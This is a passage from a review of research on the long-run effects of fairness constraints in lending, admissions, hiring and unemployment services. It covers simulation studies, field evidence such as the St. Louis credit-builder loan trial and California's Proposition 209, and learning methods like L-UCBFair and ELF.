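In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate borrowers who stop applying when they feel unfairly treated. An applicant who would repay leaves after two rejections in a row. Each applicant has ten contacts, eight of them from the applicant's own group, and a rejected applicant also leaves if they see the lender rejecting their group more often than the other among these contacts. People whom the lender correctly rejects as likely defaulters leave too.

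Besides the two familiar constraints, they test a causal one, which requires that a person's chance of approval in a future round not depend on their group. The last column of the table shows how much the decisions over all five rounds cause the two groups' outcomes to differ, with zero meaning no difference.

| Policy | Accuracy, round 5 | Still applying, round 5 | Retention gap, round 2 | Retention gap, round 5 | Long-term unfairness, round 5 |
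|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 73.4% | 15.0% | 26.6 points | 14.0 points | 0.244 |
| Demographic parity | 68.5% | 18.0% | 9.4 points | 2.8 points | 0.610 |
| Equal opportunity | 69.0% | 22.4% | 4.2 points | 3.6 points | 0.329 |
| Causal constraint | 68.3% | 24.2% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points | 0.053 |

Since the groups start at about the same size, the first row implies that roughly 22% of group A and 8% of group B are still applying to the unconstrained lender in round 5. All three constraints narrow this gap considerably, but under demographic parity group A leaves faster than group B.

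The unconstrained policy scores better on long-term unfairness than demographic parity or equal opportunity, but this is partly survivorship bias, because many of the people it treated badly have left and are not counted. When Dankloff and colleagues kept everyone in the simulation, measured unfairness rose under the unconstrained policy and equal opportunity but hardly changed under the causal constraint. A lender that audits only its current applicants could therefore appear fairer because it has driven people away.

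In this model, people can feel unfairly treated even when the lender treats both groups equally. Suppose the lender rejects 30% of each group. An applicant with only two contacts in the other group has a 49% chance of seeing both accepted. A single rejection among the applicant's remaining eight contacts would then make the lender look biased. Overall, nearly half of rejected applicants would conclude that the lender was treating their group worse.

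The exact figures deserve little weight because the borrowers and their reactions are invented. The simulation also automatically improves group A's features by 1.0 each round, compared with 0.2 for group B, so some of the long-term difference is built in. Even under the best policy, three quarters of applicants leave within five rounds, partly because likely defaulters stop applying after being correctly rejected.

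### Protecting the worst-served group

Hashimoto and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. They train the system to minimise its loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit, rather than its average loss. Training ignores users whose loss is below a cutoff and squares the excess for everyone else. With a cutoff of 0.5, a user with a loss of 0.4 adds nothing to the total, and one with a loss of 0.9 adds 16 times as much as one with a loss of 0.6. If the system serves a group badly, that group's members account for much of the total that training reduces.

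The designer has to choose the smallest group share the method should protect. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if the method keeps every group's loss low enough, no group's share falls below this minimum, though they acknowledge that the condition is hard to check in practice. In the classification task, the method kept accuracy at about 80%, and accuracy was 75% for a group that made up 1% of the data.

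They also tested the method on text autocompletion, using tweets in African American English and Standard American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to copy ten tweets each and say whether they would keep using the system. With the method, the share who said yes rose from 70% to 85% for tweets in African American English and fell slightly for tweets in Standard American English. If those rates held in every round, the African American English group would eventually double in size, from 333 to 667 users for every 100 who arrive each round. But the workers were answering a hypothetical question, and the dialect they were assigned may not have been their own.

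Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions. The people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination, and some may have high losses only because their data is noisy.

### Setting a target for participation

In *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies*, Raab, Boczar and colleagues (2024) constrain participation directly by limiting the variance between groups in the share of potential users who take part. A myopic decision-maker can't work towards this target because it assumes that its policy doesn't affect participation.

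Their example is a firm that can improve its service to one group only by making it worse for the other. The squares of the two quality levels add to 1, and participation falls steeply once quality drops below about 0.62. In the table, I apply their formula to a firm that repeatedly chooses the best policy for its current users. Total value is participation times quality, with 100 potential users in each group.

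| | Quality (A, B) | Participation (A, B) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75, 0.66 | 93%, 70% | 116 |
| After one revision | 0.80, 0.60 | 97%, 40% | 102 |
| After two revisions | 0.93, 0.38 | 100%, 1% | 93 |
| Equal service | 0.71, 0.71 | 85%, 85% | 120 |

Before the first revision, the firm expects a small gain because more of its current users belong to group A. But it loses value because group B leaves in response. Serving both groups equally would have been better for the firm and group B.

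*Fairness as an Investment* (2026) makes a similar case for companies that pay households to shift their electricity use. In a Norwegian experiment, households that had responded more to recent requests also made larger cuts when asked again. Spreading requests more fairly might therefore keep more households involved, although some of the responsive households may have been keener from the start.

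To reach the target in Raab and colleagues' method, the decision-maker tries small random changes to its policy and observes how participation responds. It then adjusts the policy to reduce the gap and, once the gap is within the limit, to improve its own results. Raab and colleagues prove that, if the measurements are accurate, this process converges to a policy that meets the target and that no small change can improve. Their method reached such a policy in every experiment with census and film-preference data, while methods that ignored the effect on participation rarely did. The experiments used real data on people but assumed the participation curves.

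Unlike the approach of Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, this one doesn't require knowing in advance why people leave. But the gap may stay large for many rounds before the policy converges, and it grew temporarily in an experiment with three income groups. Raab and colleagues warn that noisy measurements could also increase the gap for a while, which may be unacceptable if people need the service.

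## What field studies show about how people respond to being accepted or rejected

People who get a loan usually differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups afterwards doesn't reveal what the loan did. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (Burke, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised comparison at a credit union in St. Louis, where access to a special loan had no effect on credit scores on average. Yet among members encouraged to take the loan, the scores of those who took it improved by 11 points more than the scores of those who didn't, because the people who chose it had credit that was already improving.

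A regulator who had only the first comparison would have concluded that acceptance helps people. Randomised trials and sudden policy changes provide better evidence, but there are few of them and their results don't all agree.

### A loan that helped some borrowers and set others back

The loan in St. Louis was a credit-builder loan, a product for people with a poor credit record or none. The credit union puts $600 in a locked account. The borrower makes 12 monthly payments of about $54, and the credit union releases $50 after each one. The borrower gets no money up front and pays a small fee to save, but credit bureaus record the payments like those on an ordinary instalment loan.

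Burke and colleagues recruited 1,531 members who were interested in the loan. They encouraged 789 to open one on the spot and told the other 742 to complete about 50 minutes of online financial education first. Only six people started the course, and staff often waived it, but the extra step still discouraged many people. Within 18 months, 30% of the first group had taken the loan, compared with 12% of the second. Because the groups were assigned at random, any later difference between the two whole groups should come from the loan.

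Among people who already had a credit score, easier access to the loan changed their score by −1.9 points on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Burke and colleagues then used machine learning to look for people who responded differently. Responses differed most by how much instalment borrowing, such as car loans, people were already doing.

| Existing instalment borrowing | Effect on score after 6 months | After 12 months |
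|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +15 | +13 |
| Highest third | −17 | −15 |

These are average effects on everyone given easier access, including the many who never took the loan. Easier access raised take-up by only 18 percentage points, so the effect on people who borrowed because of it must have been about 5.5 times as large. For the lowest third, Burke and colleagues estimate this effect at 70 to 80 points. That is close to the 75 points per repaid loan that Liu and colleagues assumed in their lending model, but the match is partly luck, because the trial's margin of error runs from under 10 points to over 150 and the estimate includes people who paid late.

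The people with the most existing debt fell further behind on their payments, mainly on their other loans, so a lender that looked only at repayment of its own loan would have missed most of the harm. Payments on that loan were $54, and 64% of the participants had less than that in their accounts at the credit union.

These results fit poorly with the outcome curve's assumption that a loan does more good the higher the borrower's score. The participants who gained were the third with the least instalment borrowing, and their average score at the start was about 535, compared with about 560 for all participants who had a score. A lender who wanted to help people would have done better to ask about existing debts than to change the score threshold.

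It is also unclear whether the people whose scores rose became more qualified. Burke and colleagues found no evidence that they paid their bills more reliably, but they became about 6 percentage points more likely to have both an instalment loan and a credit card or similar account open, a combination that raises credit scores. If that explains much of the gain, the next lender would see a better score for someone no more likely to repay than before.

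After 18 months, Burke and colleagues could no longer detect any difference in effect between types of borrowers. The loan provided no cash, so the trial can't show what happens when someone uses an ordinary loan to buy a car for commuting.

### Effort before anyone applies

For a college, the more important response may come from pupils who haven't applied yet. In Coate and Loury's model, an easier standard can raise or lower their effort, depending on how strict the old standard was.

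A US Supreme Court ruling that allowed affirmative action again in three states created a natural experiment. Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024), in *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, used national data on the SAT, a college admission test, and found that the ruling raised the scores of both white and minority pupils. In Texas school records, racial gaps in grades, attendance and college applications narrowed. Minority pupils' gains were mostly in the top half of the test-score distribution, where the policy had most increased the reward for studying.

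The effect on white pupils is interesting because the policy presumably made it harder for them to get into selective colleges. In Coate and Loury's terms, both groups can respond by investing more if the old standard was too strict for one and too lenient for the other. The study also supports Mouzannar and colleagues' assumption that a college's policy changes the qualifications of later applicants, not only those of the students it admits.

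Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative action and human capital investment*, tested the incentive more directly with a randomised experiment. They paid pupils according to their rank in a mathematics exam and used a website to track how much the pupils studied. When the rules favoured disadvantaged pupils, most of those pupils studied more and did better in the exam, but the most able of them performed worse.

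That decline is what one would expect from pupils who can now win without trying as hard. It is compatible with the Texas results, where the stronger pupils improved, because the top half of a state's minority pupils includes many who would have been unsure of a place at a selective college. In both studies, a preference seems to have encouraged people when it gave them a realistic chance of a prize or a college place. The disincentive appeared only in the experiment, among the pupils who needed the preference least.

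This is more encouraging for affirmative action than the patronising equilibrium, in which lower standards discourage most of the group. However, neither study tested a rule that required equal acceptance rates. Most people still have a reason to work under a preference that doesn't guarantee their acceptance, but they might not under such a rule.

### After admission: California's Proposition 209

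Most of the evidence on the mismatch hypothesis comes from the University of California, where Proposition 209 banned racial preferences starting in 1998. Before the ban, the preferences were large. Berkeley, one of the most selective campuses, ranked applicants on an index that combined grades and test scores and had a maximum of 8,000. In 1994 and 1995, minority applicants with an index between 6,000 and 7,100 were 80 percentage points more likely to be admitted than other applicants with the same index.

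In *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, Bleemer (2021) tracked everyone who applied to the University of California as a freshman from 1994 to 2002, wherever they enrolled, and linked them to their later wages in California. The study compares how outcomes changed after the affirmative action ban for minority applicants, mainly Black and Hispanic, and for white and Asian applicants with similar academic records. If minority students had been held back by mismatch, meaning that they attended colleges too selective for their academic preparation, they should have done better after the ban, when they enrolled at less selective ones.

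Instead, they did worse:

- among minority applicants in the lowest quarter of the index, the share who earned a bachelor's degree fell by 4.3 percentage points;
- among all minority applicants, the share with a science, technology, engineering or mathematics degree fell by 1.0 point, and the share with a graduate degree by 1.3 points;
- average wages between the ages of 24 and 34 fell by 5%.

The averages include applicants whose choice of college didn't change, so the effect on those who lost a place must have been larger. The fall in wages came from Hispanic applicants. Bleemer found no evidence of lower wages among Black applicants, even though the ban affected their enrolment and degrees similarly. Admission to a more selective campus therefore seems to have helped both groups in education but raised earnings only for Hispanic applicants.

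The case for mismatch is strongest in science. In *University Differences in the Graduation of Minorities in STEM Fields*, Arcidiacono, Aucejo and Hotz (2016) studied students who enrolled at the university from 1995 to 1997, before the ban. Among students who planned to study science, 24.6% of minority students graduated in it within five years, compared with 43.9% of other students. Preparation also differed widely. At Berkeley, the typical admitted minority student had a lower preparation score than 93% of the other admitted students.

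Minority students were more likely to graduate within five years at Berkeley (68.4%) than at Riverside, the least selective campus (59.2%). But those at Berkeley were also much better prepared, so the raw rates can't show whether students would have done better at a different campus. Arcidiacono and colleagues therefore modeled how students choose and complete their subjects, using the list of campuses that had accepted or rejected each student to allow for differences that test scores miss. According to the model, less-prepared minority students at the top campuses would have been more likely to graduate in science at lower-ranked campuses. In other subjects, the model found that students at almost every level of preparation were more likely to graduate at higher-ranked campuses.

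The ban then moved many minority students to less selective colleges, and fewer of them earned science degrees. This counts against the model's prediction, but it isn't a perfect test. In the model, students move from one University of California campus to another, whereas many of the weaker applicants affected by the ban left for less selective public colleges outside the system. Bleemer also found that the ban made no observable difference to minority students' grades in introductory science courses or to how many continued. Earlier schooling explained most of the gap in those courses.

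*Affirmative Action and University Fit* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It found that graduation rates among the university's minority students rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban, and it attributes 18% of the rise, or about 0.8 points, to a better match between students and campuses.

The two results can both be correct because they cover different people. Suppose a university has 100 minority students. Sixty are well prepared, and 80% of them graduate. Half of the other 40 graduate, so the overall graduation rate for the 100 students is 68%. Now suppose the university had rejected those 40 and they had gone to other colleges, where 40% of them graduated. The university's own rate would rise to 80%, but the number of graduates among the original 100 would fall from 68 to 64. Figures that follow every applicant are therefore the right ones for judging how rejection affects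 people.

The ban also changed who applied. Bleemer estimates that the university received about 250 fewer applications a year from Black students and 900 fewer from Hispanic students, and that almost 80% of these students, or roughly 900 a year, would probably have got into at least one campus. This is evidence from real data of the kind of response that the simulations of group retention assume. The change in applicants could also have distorted Bleemer's other results, since the minority students who still applied may have been unusual, but controlling for school, ethnicity and academic record in more detail changed those results little.

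The effect of a rejection depends on where the applicant goes next. To see whether the preferences had harmed other applicants, Bleemer compared white and Asian applicants just above and just below Berkeley's admission threshold before the ban. Those just below it went to other universities and ended up with similar degrees and wages, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out some benefit from getting in.

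### Hiring after an obligation ends

In the laboratory test by Dianat and colleagues, the hiring gains disappeared after the subsidy ended. Real employers in the United States seem to have behaved differently, at least until the early 2000s.

Executive Order 11246, signed in 1965, required companies with sizeable federal contracts to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities at least in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Companies came under this obligation and left it at different times as they won and lost contracts. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used data on individual workplaces from 1978 to 2004 to track what happened before and after each change.

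The Black share of a workplace's employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the five years after the workplace first came under the rule, and by another 0.8 points in the five years after it left. The effect was still visible more than a decade later. Although these increases are small, Miller calculates that a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the whole workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between Black and white Americans.

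The increase was just as large among employers that never won another contract, so the hope of winning one can't easily explain why employers kept going. Coate and Loury's mechanism can't easily explain it either, because workers had little reason to invest more in their skills when only some potential employers were under the obligation.

Miller suggests that employers had learned to choose better. More accurate tests, trained recruiters or contacts at local schools make it easier to spot strong candidates in a group the employer rates low on average. An obligation to hire from that group makes these improvements worth paying for, and an employer that has paid for them has no reason to stop using them. The models described so far mostly leave this out, because in them a decision-maker can comply only by moving its thresholds.

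The evidence for this explanation is suggestive, but Miller can't rule out that employers revised their beliefs, or that Black employees made the workplace more attractive to other Black workers. Court-ordered quotas for police departments had a weaker lasting effect. After the orders ended, the Black share of officers stopped growing but didn't fall.

Persistence also makes a policy's effect easy to underestimate. Suppose the rule raises the Black share of a company's workforce from 10% to 12%, and the share stays at 12% after the contract ends. If half of the companies without a contract used to have one, the average share among companies without a contract is 11%. Comparing current contractors with all other companies would then show an effect of 1 percentage point instead of 2. Miller argues that earlier studies, some of which found almost no effect after 1980, made this mistake.

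The result may not apply to more recent decades. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* uses census data linking employers and employees from 2000 to 2014 and an approach based on Miller's. It finds that winning a contract had no effect on hiring or the make-up of the workforce for any minority group, so there were no gains that could outlast the obligation. The government was checking few employers by then. Even in 2004, an unusually busy year, it reviewed about 1% of the workplaces covered.

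### Fair predictions of long-term unemployment

Employment services in several countries use algorithms to predict which newly unemployed people will stay unemployed for a long time. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, asked what would happen if these predictions had to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity. In this setting, being accepted means getting a place on a programme such as job training.

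Zezulka and Genin used Swiss records collected in 2003 to estimate how long-term unemployment among women and men would have changed if an algorithm had guided who got places in employment programmes. The records cover roughly 100,000 unemployed people aged 24 to 55. They show who joined one of six kinds of programme and who became long-term unemployed, which happened to 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men. The policies they compare were simulated, and the estimated benefits of each programme come from past records rather than an experiment.

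In the simulations, both constraints made the programmes less effective at reducing long-term unemployment overall and at closing the gap between women and men.

Demographic parity usually gives the disadvantaged group more acceptances, but it can reduce the help women get from a service that accepts the people at highest risk first, because such a service already accepts more women than men. For example, suppose a service has 400 places for 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 220 of the women and 180 of the men are at high risk. Suppose also that a place reduces the chance of long-term unemployment by 10 percentage points for people at high risk and by 5 points for everyone else.

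| Rule | Places (women, men) | Cases of long-term unemployment prevented (women, men) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 220, 180 | 22, 18 |
| Same share of women and men | 200, 200 | 20, 19 |

With the constraint, the service prevents 39 cases instead of 40 and narrows the gap by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.4. We therefore have to check which group gets more acceptances without a constraint before asking whether the constraint will help group B.

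Zezulka and Genin also tested a policy like one planned in Austria, which would concentrate help on people with middling prospects because those with the worst prospects supposedly wouldn't benefit. The policy was no more efficient than helping those at highest risk first. The best results came from predicting how much each person would gain from each programme. As with the credit-builder loan, predicting whether someone will succeed or fail is different from predicting how acceptance will affect them.

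### From the people studied to the people a constraint would reach

None of these studies imposed a formal fairness constraint on a working algorithm and then followed the people it accepted and rejected. Berkeley's preferences lowered the admission standard for minority applicants without requiring equal acceptance rates. Federal contractors had to set goals and make an effort to meet them, which left them far more discretion than a formula would. Zezulka and Genin come closest to testing a constraint, but only in simulation.

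The studies also don't supply the four transition probabilities that Zhang and colleagues' model needs. The credit-builder trial measured an average effect near zero, which could mean that the loan did nothing or that it helped half the borrowers and hurt the other half. Burke and colleagues could distinguish these two possibilities because they knew people's debts before the trial began, but debts alone don't show who was qualified.

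Effects measured near a threshold may not hold for people further from it. The trial in St. Louis measured the effect on people who took the loan only when it was easy to get. Bleemer's comparison at Berkeley covers white and Asian applicants who were narrowly admitted or rejected. It would have been a poor guide to the effect on minority applicants with much lower index scores, who lost a lot when the preferences ended. A constraint can affect people even further from the threshold. In the earlier lending example where demographic parity overshot, a study of the first few extra loans would have suggested that the constraint was good for group B.

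Accepting a few applicants at random would also help here, if the lender chose them from the whole range of scores and tracked all their debts, and those of similar rejected applicants, for several years. But there is least evidence about applicants far below the threshold, and the experiment is hardest to justify for them because many of their loans would probably end in default.

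## Decision rules that aim at long-run outcomes directly

A fairness constraint regulates each round of decisions, and its long-run result depends on how people respond. A policymaker can instead start from the result. In the formulation of Rateike and colleagues, the policymaker picks a fair state of the population and looks for a policy that reaches and maintains it. In an earlier example, accepting 50% of group A and 75% of group B did this, and half of each group ended up qualified. The bank that raised group B's scores within a profit budget had a similar aim, but only for one round.

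The lender in the first example knew every transition probability. A real lender would have to learn how people respond, either from new decisions or from old records.

### Adding up unfairness over many rounds

Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, treat the problem as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions pay off over time. Their formulation has five parts:

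- The state is the current population, meaning how scores and qualifications are distributed in each group.
- The action is the decision rule for the round, such as a threshold for each group.
- The dynamics determine how likely each possible next state is, given the current state and the action. The decision-maker may not know them at first.
- The reward, r, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the round went for the decision-maker.
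- The disparity, D, also from 0 to 1, measures how unfair the round was.

Over a fixed number of rounds, H, the decision-maker tries to

maximise the expected sum of r, while keeping the expected sum of (1 − D) at or above a chosen minimum.

The disparity can be based on the gap in acceptance rates, as in demographic parity, or on the gap in qualification rates. A myopic lender can't reduce the qualification gap, because its decisions affect qualification rates only later.

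The leg-up population from earlier shows how much this choice matters. When the lender accepts 45% of both groups, 48% of group A and 38% of group B are qualified. Suppose the lender raises group B's acceptance rate to 70%, which halves the qualification gap each round. The table shows the sum of each gap over ten rounds, in percentage points.

| Acceptance rates (A, B) | Total gap in qualification rates | Total gap in acceptance rates |
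|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45% | 100 | 0 |
| 45%, 70% | 20 | 250 |

Either policy can count as fairer. With a total, a policy can also shift unfairness between rounds, since 5 points in each of ten rounds equals 50 points in one round and none in the rest.

### What the guarantee covers and who pays for the learning

Yin and colleagues designed an algorithm, L-UCBFair, that learns while it makes real decisions. It works in episodes of H rounds and fixes its policy at the start of each one. It favours actions whose consequences are still uncertain, in order to learn their effects. It also penalises disparity, and does so more heavily after an episode that was too unfair.

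They prove that the total reward lost compared with the best fair policy and the total shortfall in fairness probably both grow no faster than about the square root of the number of episodes, K. If the shortfall grew at exactly this rate and stood at 50 units after 100 episodes, it would be 100 units after 400, and the average per episode would halve from 0.5 to 0.25.

Most of this harm falls on people in the early episodes. The guarantee doesn't limit the unfairness of any single episode, and episodes that are fairer than required cancel out earlier ones that weren't fair enough. An applicant wrongly refused in the first year doesn't benefit from the later improvement.

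The guarantee also becomes informative only after a very large number of episodes. Neither total can exceed HK, because each round adds at most one unit. The proven limit is roughly proportional to H²√(d³K), where d is the number of features the algorithm uses to describe a state and an action. In one experiment, H was 100 and d was 64. If the remaining factors were 1, the limit would drop below HK only after about 2.6 billion episodes. The algorithm learned much faster in the simulations, where both loss and disparity fell over 2,000 iterations, so the simulations are stronger evidence for it than the theorem is.

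Each episode also begins with a new starting population, which a bank can't arrange. If a bank made one round of decisions a month, an episode of 100 rounds would take more than eight years. Before L-UCBFair started, Yin and colleagues trained its features on 100,000 samples from a random policy. To collect such samples, a bank would have to apply random thresholds to real applicants.

In the L-UCBFair simulations, people copy successful members of their own group, and higher acceptance rates lead to lower qualification rates. The reward in the main comparison counted only correct acceptances, with no penalty for accepting unqualified people, so a myopic decision-maker would maximize it by accepting as many people as possible. L-UCBFair earned less immediate reward but brought both groups to high qualification rates. In this population, that requires being stricter at first, so early applicants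 were again worse off for the sake of later gains.

Yin and colleagues also tested a more flexible method that has no guarantee. It puts almost no weight on disparity in the first round, then steadily increases the weight until only disparity counts in the last. This reduced total disparity but increased total loss. They acknowledge that nobody can truly validate such methods without trying them on real populations, which raises practical and ethical problems.

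### Learning from past decisions

Valdrighi and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning methods for long-term fairness have relied on either known dynamics or random exploration during learning. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, avoid new experiments by using records of earlier decisions. Their algorithm, ELF, needs the following for each person:

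- the features that the earlier model used, and the person's group;
- the decision, and the probability with which the earlier model made it;
- whether the person was in fact qualified;
- a later outcome, such as the person's savings rate two years after applying for a loan.

ELF estimates what a new policy would have done by reweighting these records. Suppose a bank's old policy gave each of 100 similar applicants from group B a 20% chance of approval. The 20 it approved later saved 8% of their income on average, and the 80 it rejected saved 4%, for an overall average of 4.8%. A new policy would raise the chance of approval to 60%. ELF therefore counts each approved applicant 0.6/0.2 = 3 times and each rejected one 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times. The estimated average under the new policy is (20 × 3 × 8% + 80 × 0.5 × 4%) / 100 = 6.4%.

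ELF uses one part of the data to choose a new model and the other part to test it. Suppose the bank wants group B to save at least 4.8% on average. ELF calculates a cautious lower estimate of that average under the new model. It returns the model if the estimate is 5.5%, for example, but returns "No Solution Found" if it is 4.2%. Weber and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of returning a model that misses the target is no higher than a limit the user sets, such as 10%.

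The first of these assumptions is that the earlier model had some chance of making every decision the new one might make. A bank that rejected everyone who scored below 600 has no records of how a loan affects someone who scores 580, however many years of data it holds. The world must also have stayed the same since the bank collected the data. Weber and colleagues point out that this becomes less plausible the longer it takes to observe the outcome.

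A third assumption is that a given decision has the same effect on a person whichever model made it. This rules out most of the responses in Coate and Loury's model, where people change their behaviour because the standard has changed. ELF also covers a single later outcome, not a population over many rounds.

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in the American foster care system. The task was to predict who would have a full-time job after leaving care, and the new model had to leave both Black and white young people better off than the existing one. In 500 trials of the main experiment, ELF never returned a model that failed this test. Methods that enforced constraints such as demographic parity or equal opportunity always failed it for Black young people and often for white ones. With 4,096 records, ELF returned a model 91% of the time. With 1,000 records, its accuracy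 was 83%, compared with more than 90% for the other methods.

However, the later outcome in this test was invented. It was a weighted average of the model's prediction (90%) and random noise (10%), so a model could improve this outcome just by predicting jobs for more people. The test is a fair check of the statistics, but it doesn't show how such predictions affect young people leaving care.

### Equal wealth instead of equal approvals

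*Simulating Eutopia*, from July 2026, compares the two kinds of goal in a simulated lending market. The market has 12,000 men (group A) and 12,000 women (group B), with starting wealth based on American census data. The average loan is $30,000. If the borrower repays, the lender earns 18% interest and the borrower's wealth rises by 17% of the loan. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses the whole loan but the borrower loses nothing.

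Each person has a fixed chance of defaulting, between 5% and 25%, and the average is 15% in both groups. Wealth and the number of applicants change over time. Members of the wealthier group apply more often, and each approval temporarily makes others in the same group more likely to apply.

The study compares a standard learner, which treats the population as fixed, with one that accounts for how its own policy changes the population. In five of the six fairness settings, the standard learner ended up approving almost everyone. This policy is barely profitable, because the lender breaks even at a default rate of 15.3%. It also made men's wealth grow about ten times as fast as women's because men applied so much more, even though the lender treated both groups alike.

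The second learner did better on profit and the wealth gap in every setting. The table shows its results after 3,000 episodes of 200 decision steps each, averaged over ten runs.

| Lender's goal besides profit | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap ($000) | Men's wealth growth ÷ women's | Loans per person (A, B) | Never received a loan (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 | not reported | not reported |
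| Equal opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 | 318, 80 | 24%, 21% |
| Equal wealth, adjustable weight | 1.30 | 72 | 1.06 | 243, 227 | 0%, 0% |
| Equal wealth, fixed weight | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 | 174, 161 | 1%, 1% |

Equal opportunity made little difference because the lender could satisfy it early. The weight on fairness rises while the lender violates the constraint and falls once it complies. The lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at similar rates, and the weight dropped to its minimum within 40 episodes. From then on, the lender simply maximised profit. It approved 65% of applications from each group, but men filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million.

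Under all three versions of the equal opportunity goal tested in the study, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan. Because default risk never changes in the study's model, a selective lender keeps turning away the same people. Women also gradually stopped applying.

A goal of equal wealth keeps affecting the lender's decisions because the wealth gap keeps reopening. With a fixed weight on equal wealth, the lender earned about two thirds of the maximum profit, and almost everyone received a loan at some point. The wealth gap grew from about $13,000 to $47,000, although the study describes it as closed. It was small only relative to each group's average wealth, which rose by roughly $750,000, an increase that also shows how unrealistic the simulated world is.

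The profit result depends on the fixed weight, which the study chose after seeing how the adjustable weights behaved. With an adjustable weight, making wealth equal cost the lender more than four fifths of its profit. The outcome also depends on how the goal is defined. When the lender tried to help whichever group was poorer, women received 790 loans each and men 80, and the gap ended up at about $3.1 million in women's favour.

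*Simulating Eutopia* concludes that a lender needs a learner that anticipates people's responses, but one of its results counts against this. When given the goal of equal wealth, another standard learner that didn't model those responses reduced the gap to $8,000 and earned 5.26 million. The choice of goal may therefore matter more than the choice of learner. The simulation also favours generous lending, because a loan in it can never harm a borrower. Under the score changes that Liu and colleagues assumed, lending to nearly everyone would have left many people worse off.

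### What fairness costs over one round and over many

A lender may still object that it can't afford to pursue an outcome goal. Jabbari and Wang measure this cost when the goal is to limit the difference between two groups' mean scores after each decision. Their "price of fairness" is the largest share of its gain that a decision-maker could lose by meeting this limit, across all possible populations.

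Over one round, limiting the gap between the groups' mean scores can cost the bank close to 100% of its profit. Suppose everyone in group A has a score of 601 and is certain to repay, while everyone in group B has a score of 600 and a 50% chance of repaying. A repayment raises the borrower's score by 10 points and earns the bank 1 unit, and a default lowers the score by 10 points and loses the bank 1 unit. Loans to group B therefore change neither its mean score nor the bank's profit. Without a limit, the bank lends to all of group A, whose mean score rises to 611. If the gap may not exceed 2 points, the bank can lend to only 10% of group A and loses 90% of its profit.

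Jabbari and Wang show that this can happen even if the groups are almost identical. Suppose 99% of each group have very low scores and never get loans, and the other 1% are as above. Lending to everyone eligible in group A now raises its mean by only 0.1 points, so a limit of 2 points would cost the bank nothing. The limit would have to be 0.02 points to take away 90% of the bank's profit. This result is a reason to be careful with very strict limits in unusual populations, but it doesn't estimate how much profit fairness constraints usually take away.

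They propose that, over many rounds, the bank lend to everyone whose score a loan would raise on average, including people on whom it loses money at first. Say a borrower costs the bank 0.25 units in each of the first four rounds and then earns it 0.5 units a round. The bank breaks even after six rounds and is 47 units ahead after 100. Scores also have a maximum, so the gap between the groups shrinks as borrowers in both approach it, and nearly all of these borrowers become profitable.

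Some borrowers default early and can no longer be reached. Jabbari and Wang prove two results that deal with this problem in different ways.

In the first, the bank keeps lending only to people who have repaid every time. With at least 99% probability, the gap eventually shrinks by at least β/2, where β measures group A's lead among people who would benefit from a loan. The price of fairness falls to roughly the chance that a borrower defaults. But the proof assumes that this chance is at most β/(N × the maximum score), where N is a large constant. If the maximum is 100, β is 10 and N is 10, every borrower must be at least 99% likely to repay. A bank would lose money on such people only if a default cost it more than 99 times what a repayment earned. At the ratios of 4 or 10 to 1 that Liu and colleagues used, the bank would lend to all of them anyway, without needing to treat the loans as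 an investment.

In the second result, the price is zero and the gap is close to zero, under much weaker assumptions about repayment. The bank makes many loans to each person before it updates their score, so good and bad luck average out. If a repayment adds 2 points and a default removes 1, a plan for 100 rounds needs about 70 loans per person in each round.

Neither result covers people whom a loan is expected to harm, because the bank never lends to them. The permitted gap must be large enough to allow for their scores, so a group with many such people can stay behind.

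The simulations are more encouraging than the theorems. With a million simulated people and 100 rounds, the investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than a myopic policy or either of two policies that limited the gap in every round. It did so even though the repayment probabilities violated an assumption of the first proof. The bank still has to survive the early losses, and competitors may lend to its customers once those customers become profitable.

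### When the model of people is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that they replace a simple rule with a model of how people respond, and the model may be wrong. To illustrate the risk, the table compares long-run qualification rates under two policies. In the first, the lender believes the leg-up model and so accepts 50% of group A and 75% of group B. In the second, it accepts 45% of both groups.

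| How people really respond | Equal acceptance (A, B) | Gap | Steering (A, B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the lender believes | 48%, 38% | 10 points | 50%, 50% | 0 points |
| Acceptance helps group B three quarters as much | 48%, 33.5% | 14.5 points | 50%, 42.5% | 7.5 points |
| Acceptance weakens motivation in both groups | 42%, 32% | 10 points | 40%, 20% | 20 points |

Steering still does better than equal acceptance if the estimated size of the effect is wrong, but if the estimated direction is wrong, the gap becomes twice as large as under the simple rule.

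Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion for prediction models that influence the people they are about. They show that using a model of people's responses that is wrong, but not too wrong, can work far better than using none, because methods without a model learn extremely slowly. Without any assumptions, finding the best decision rule would require trying every possible one, as *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) explains.

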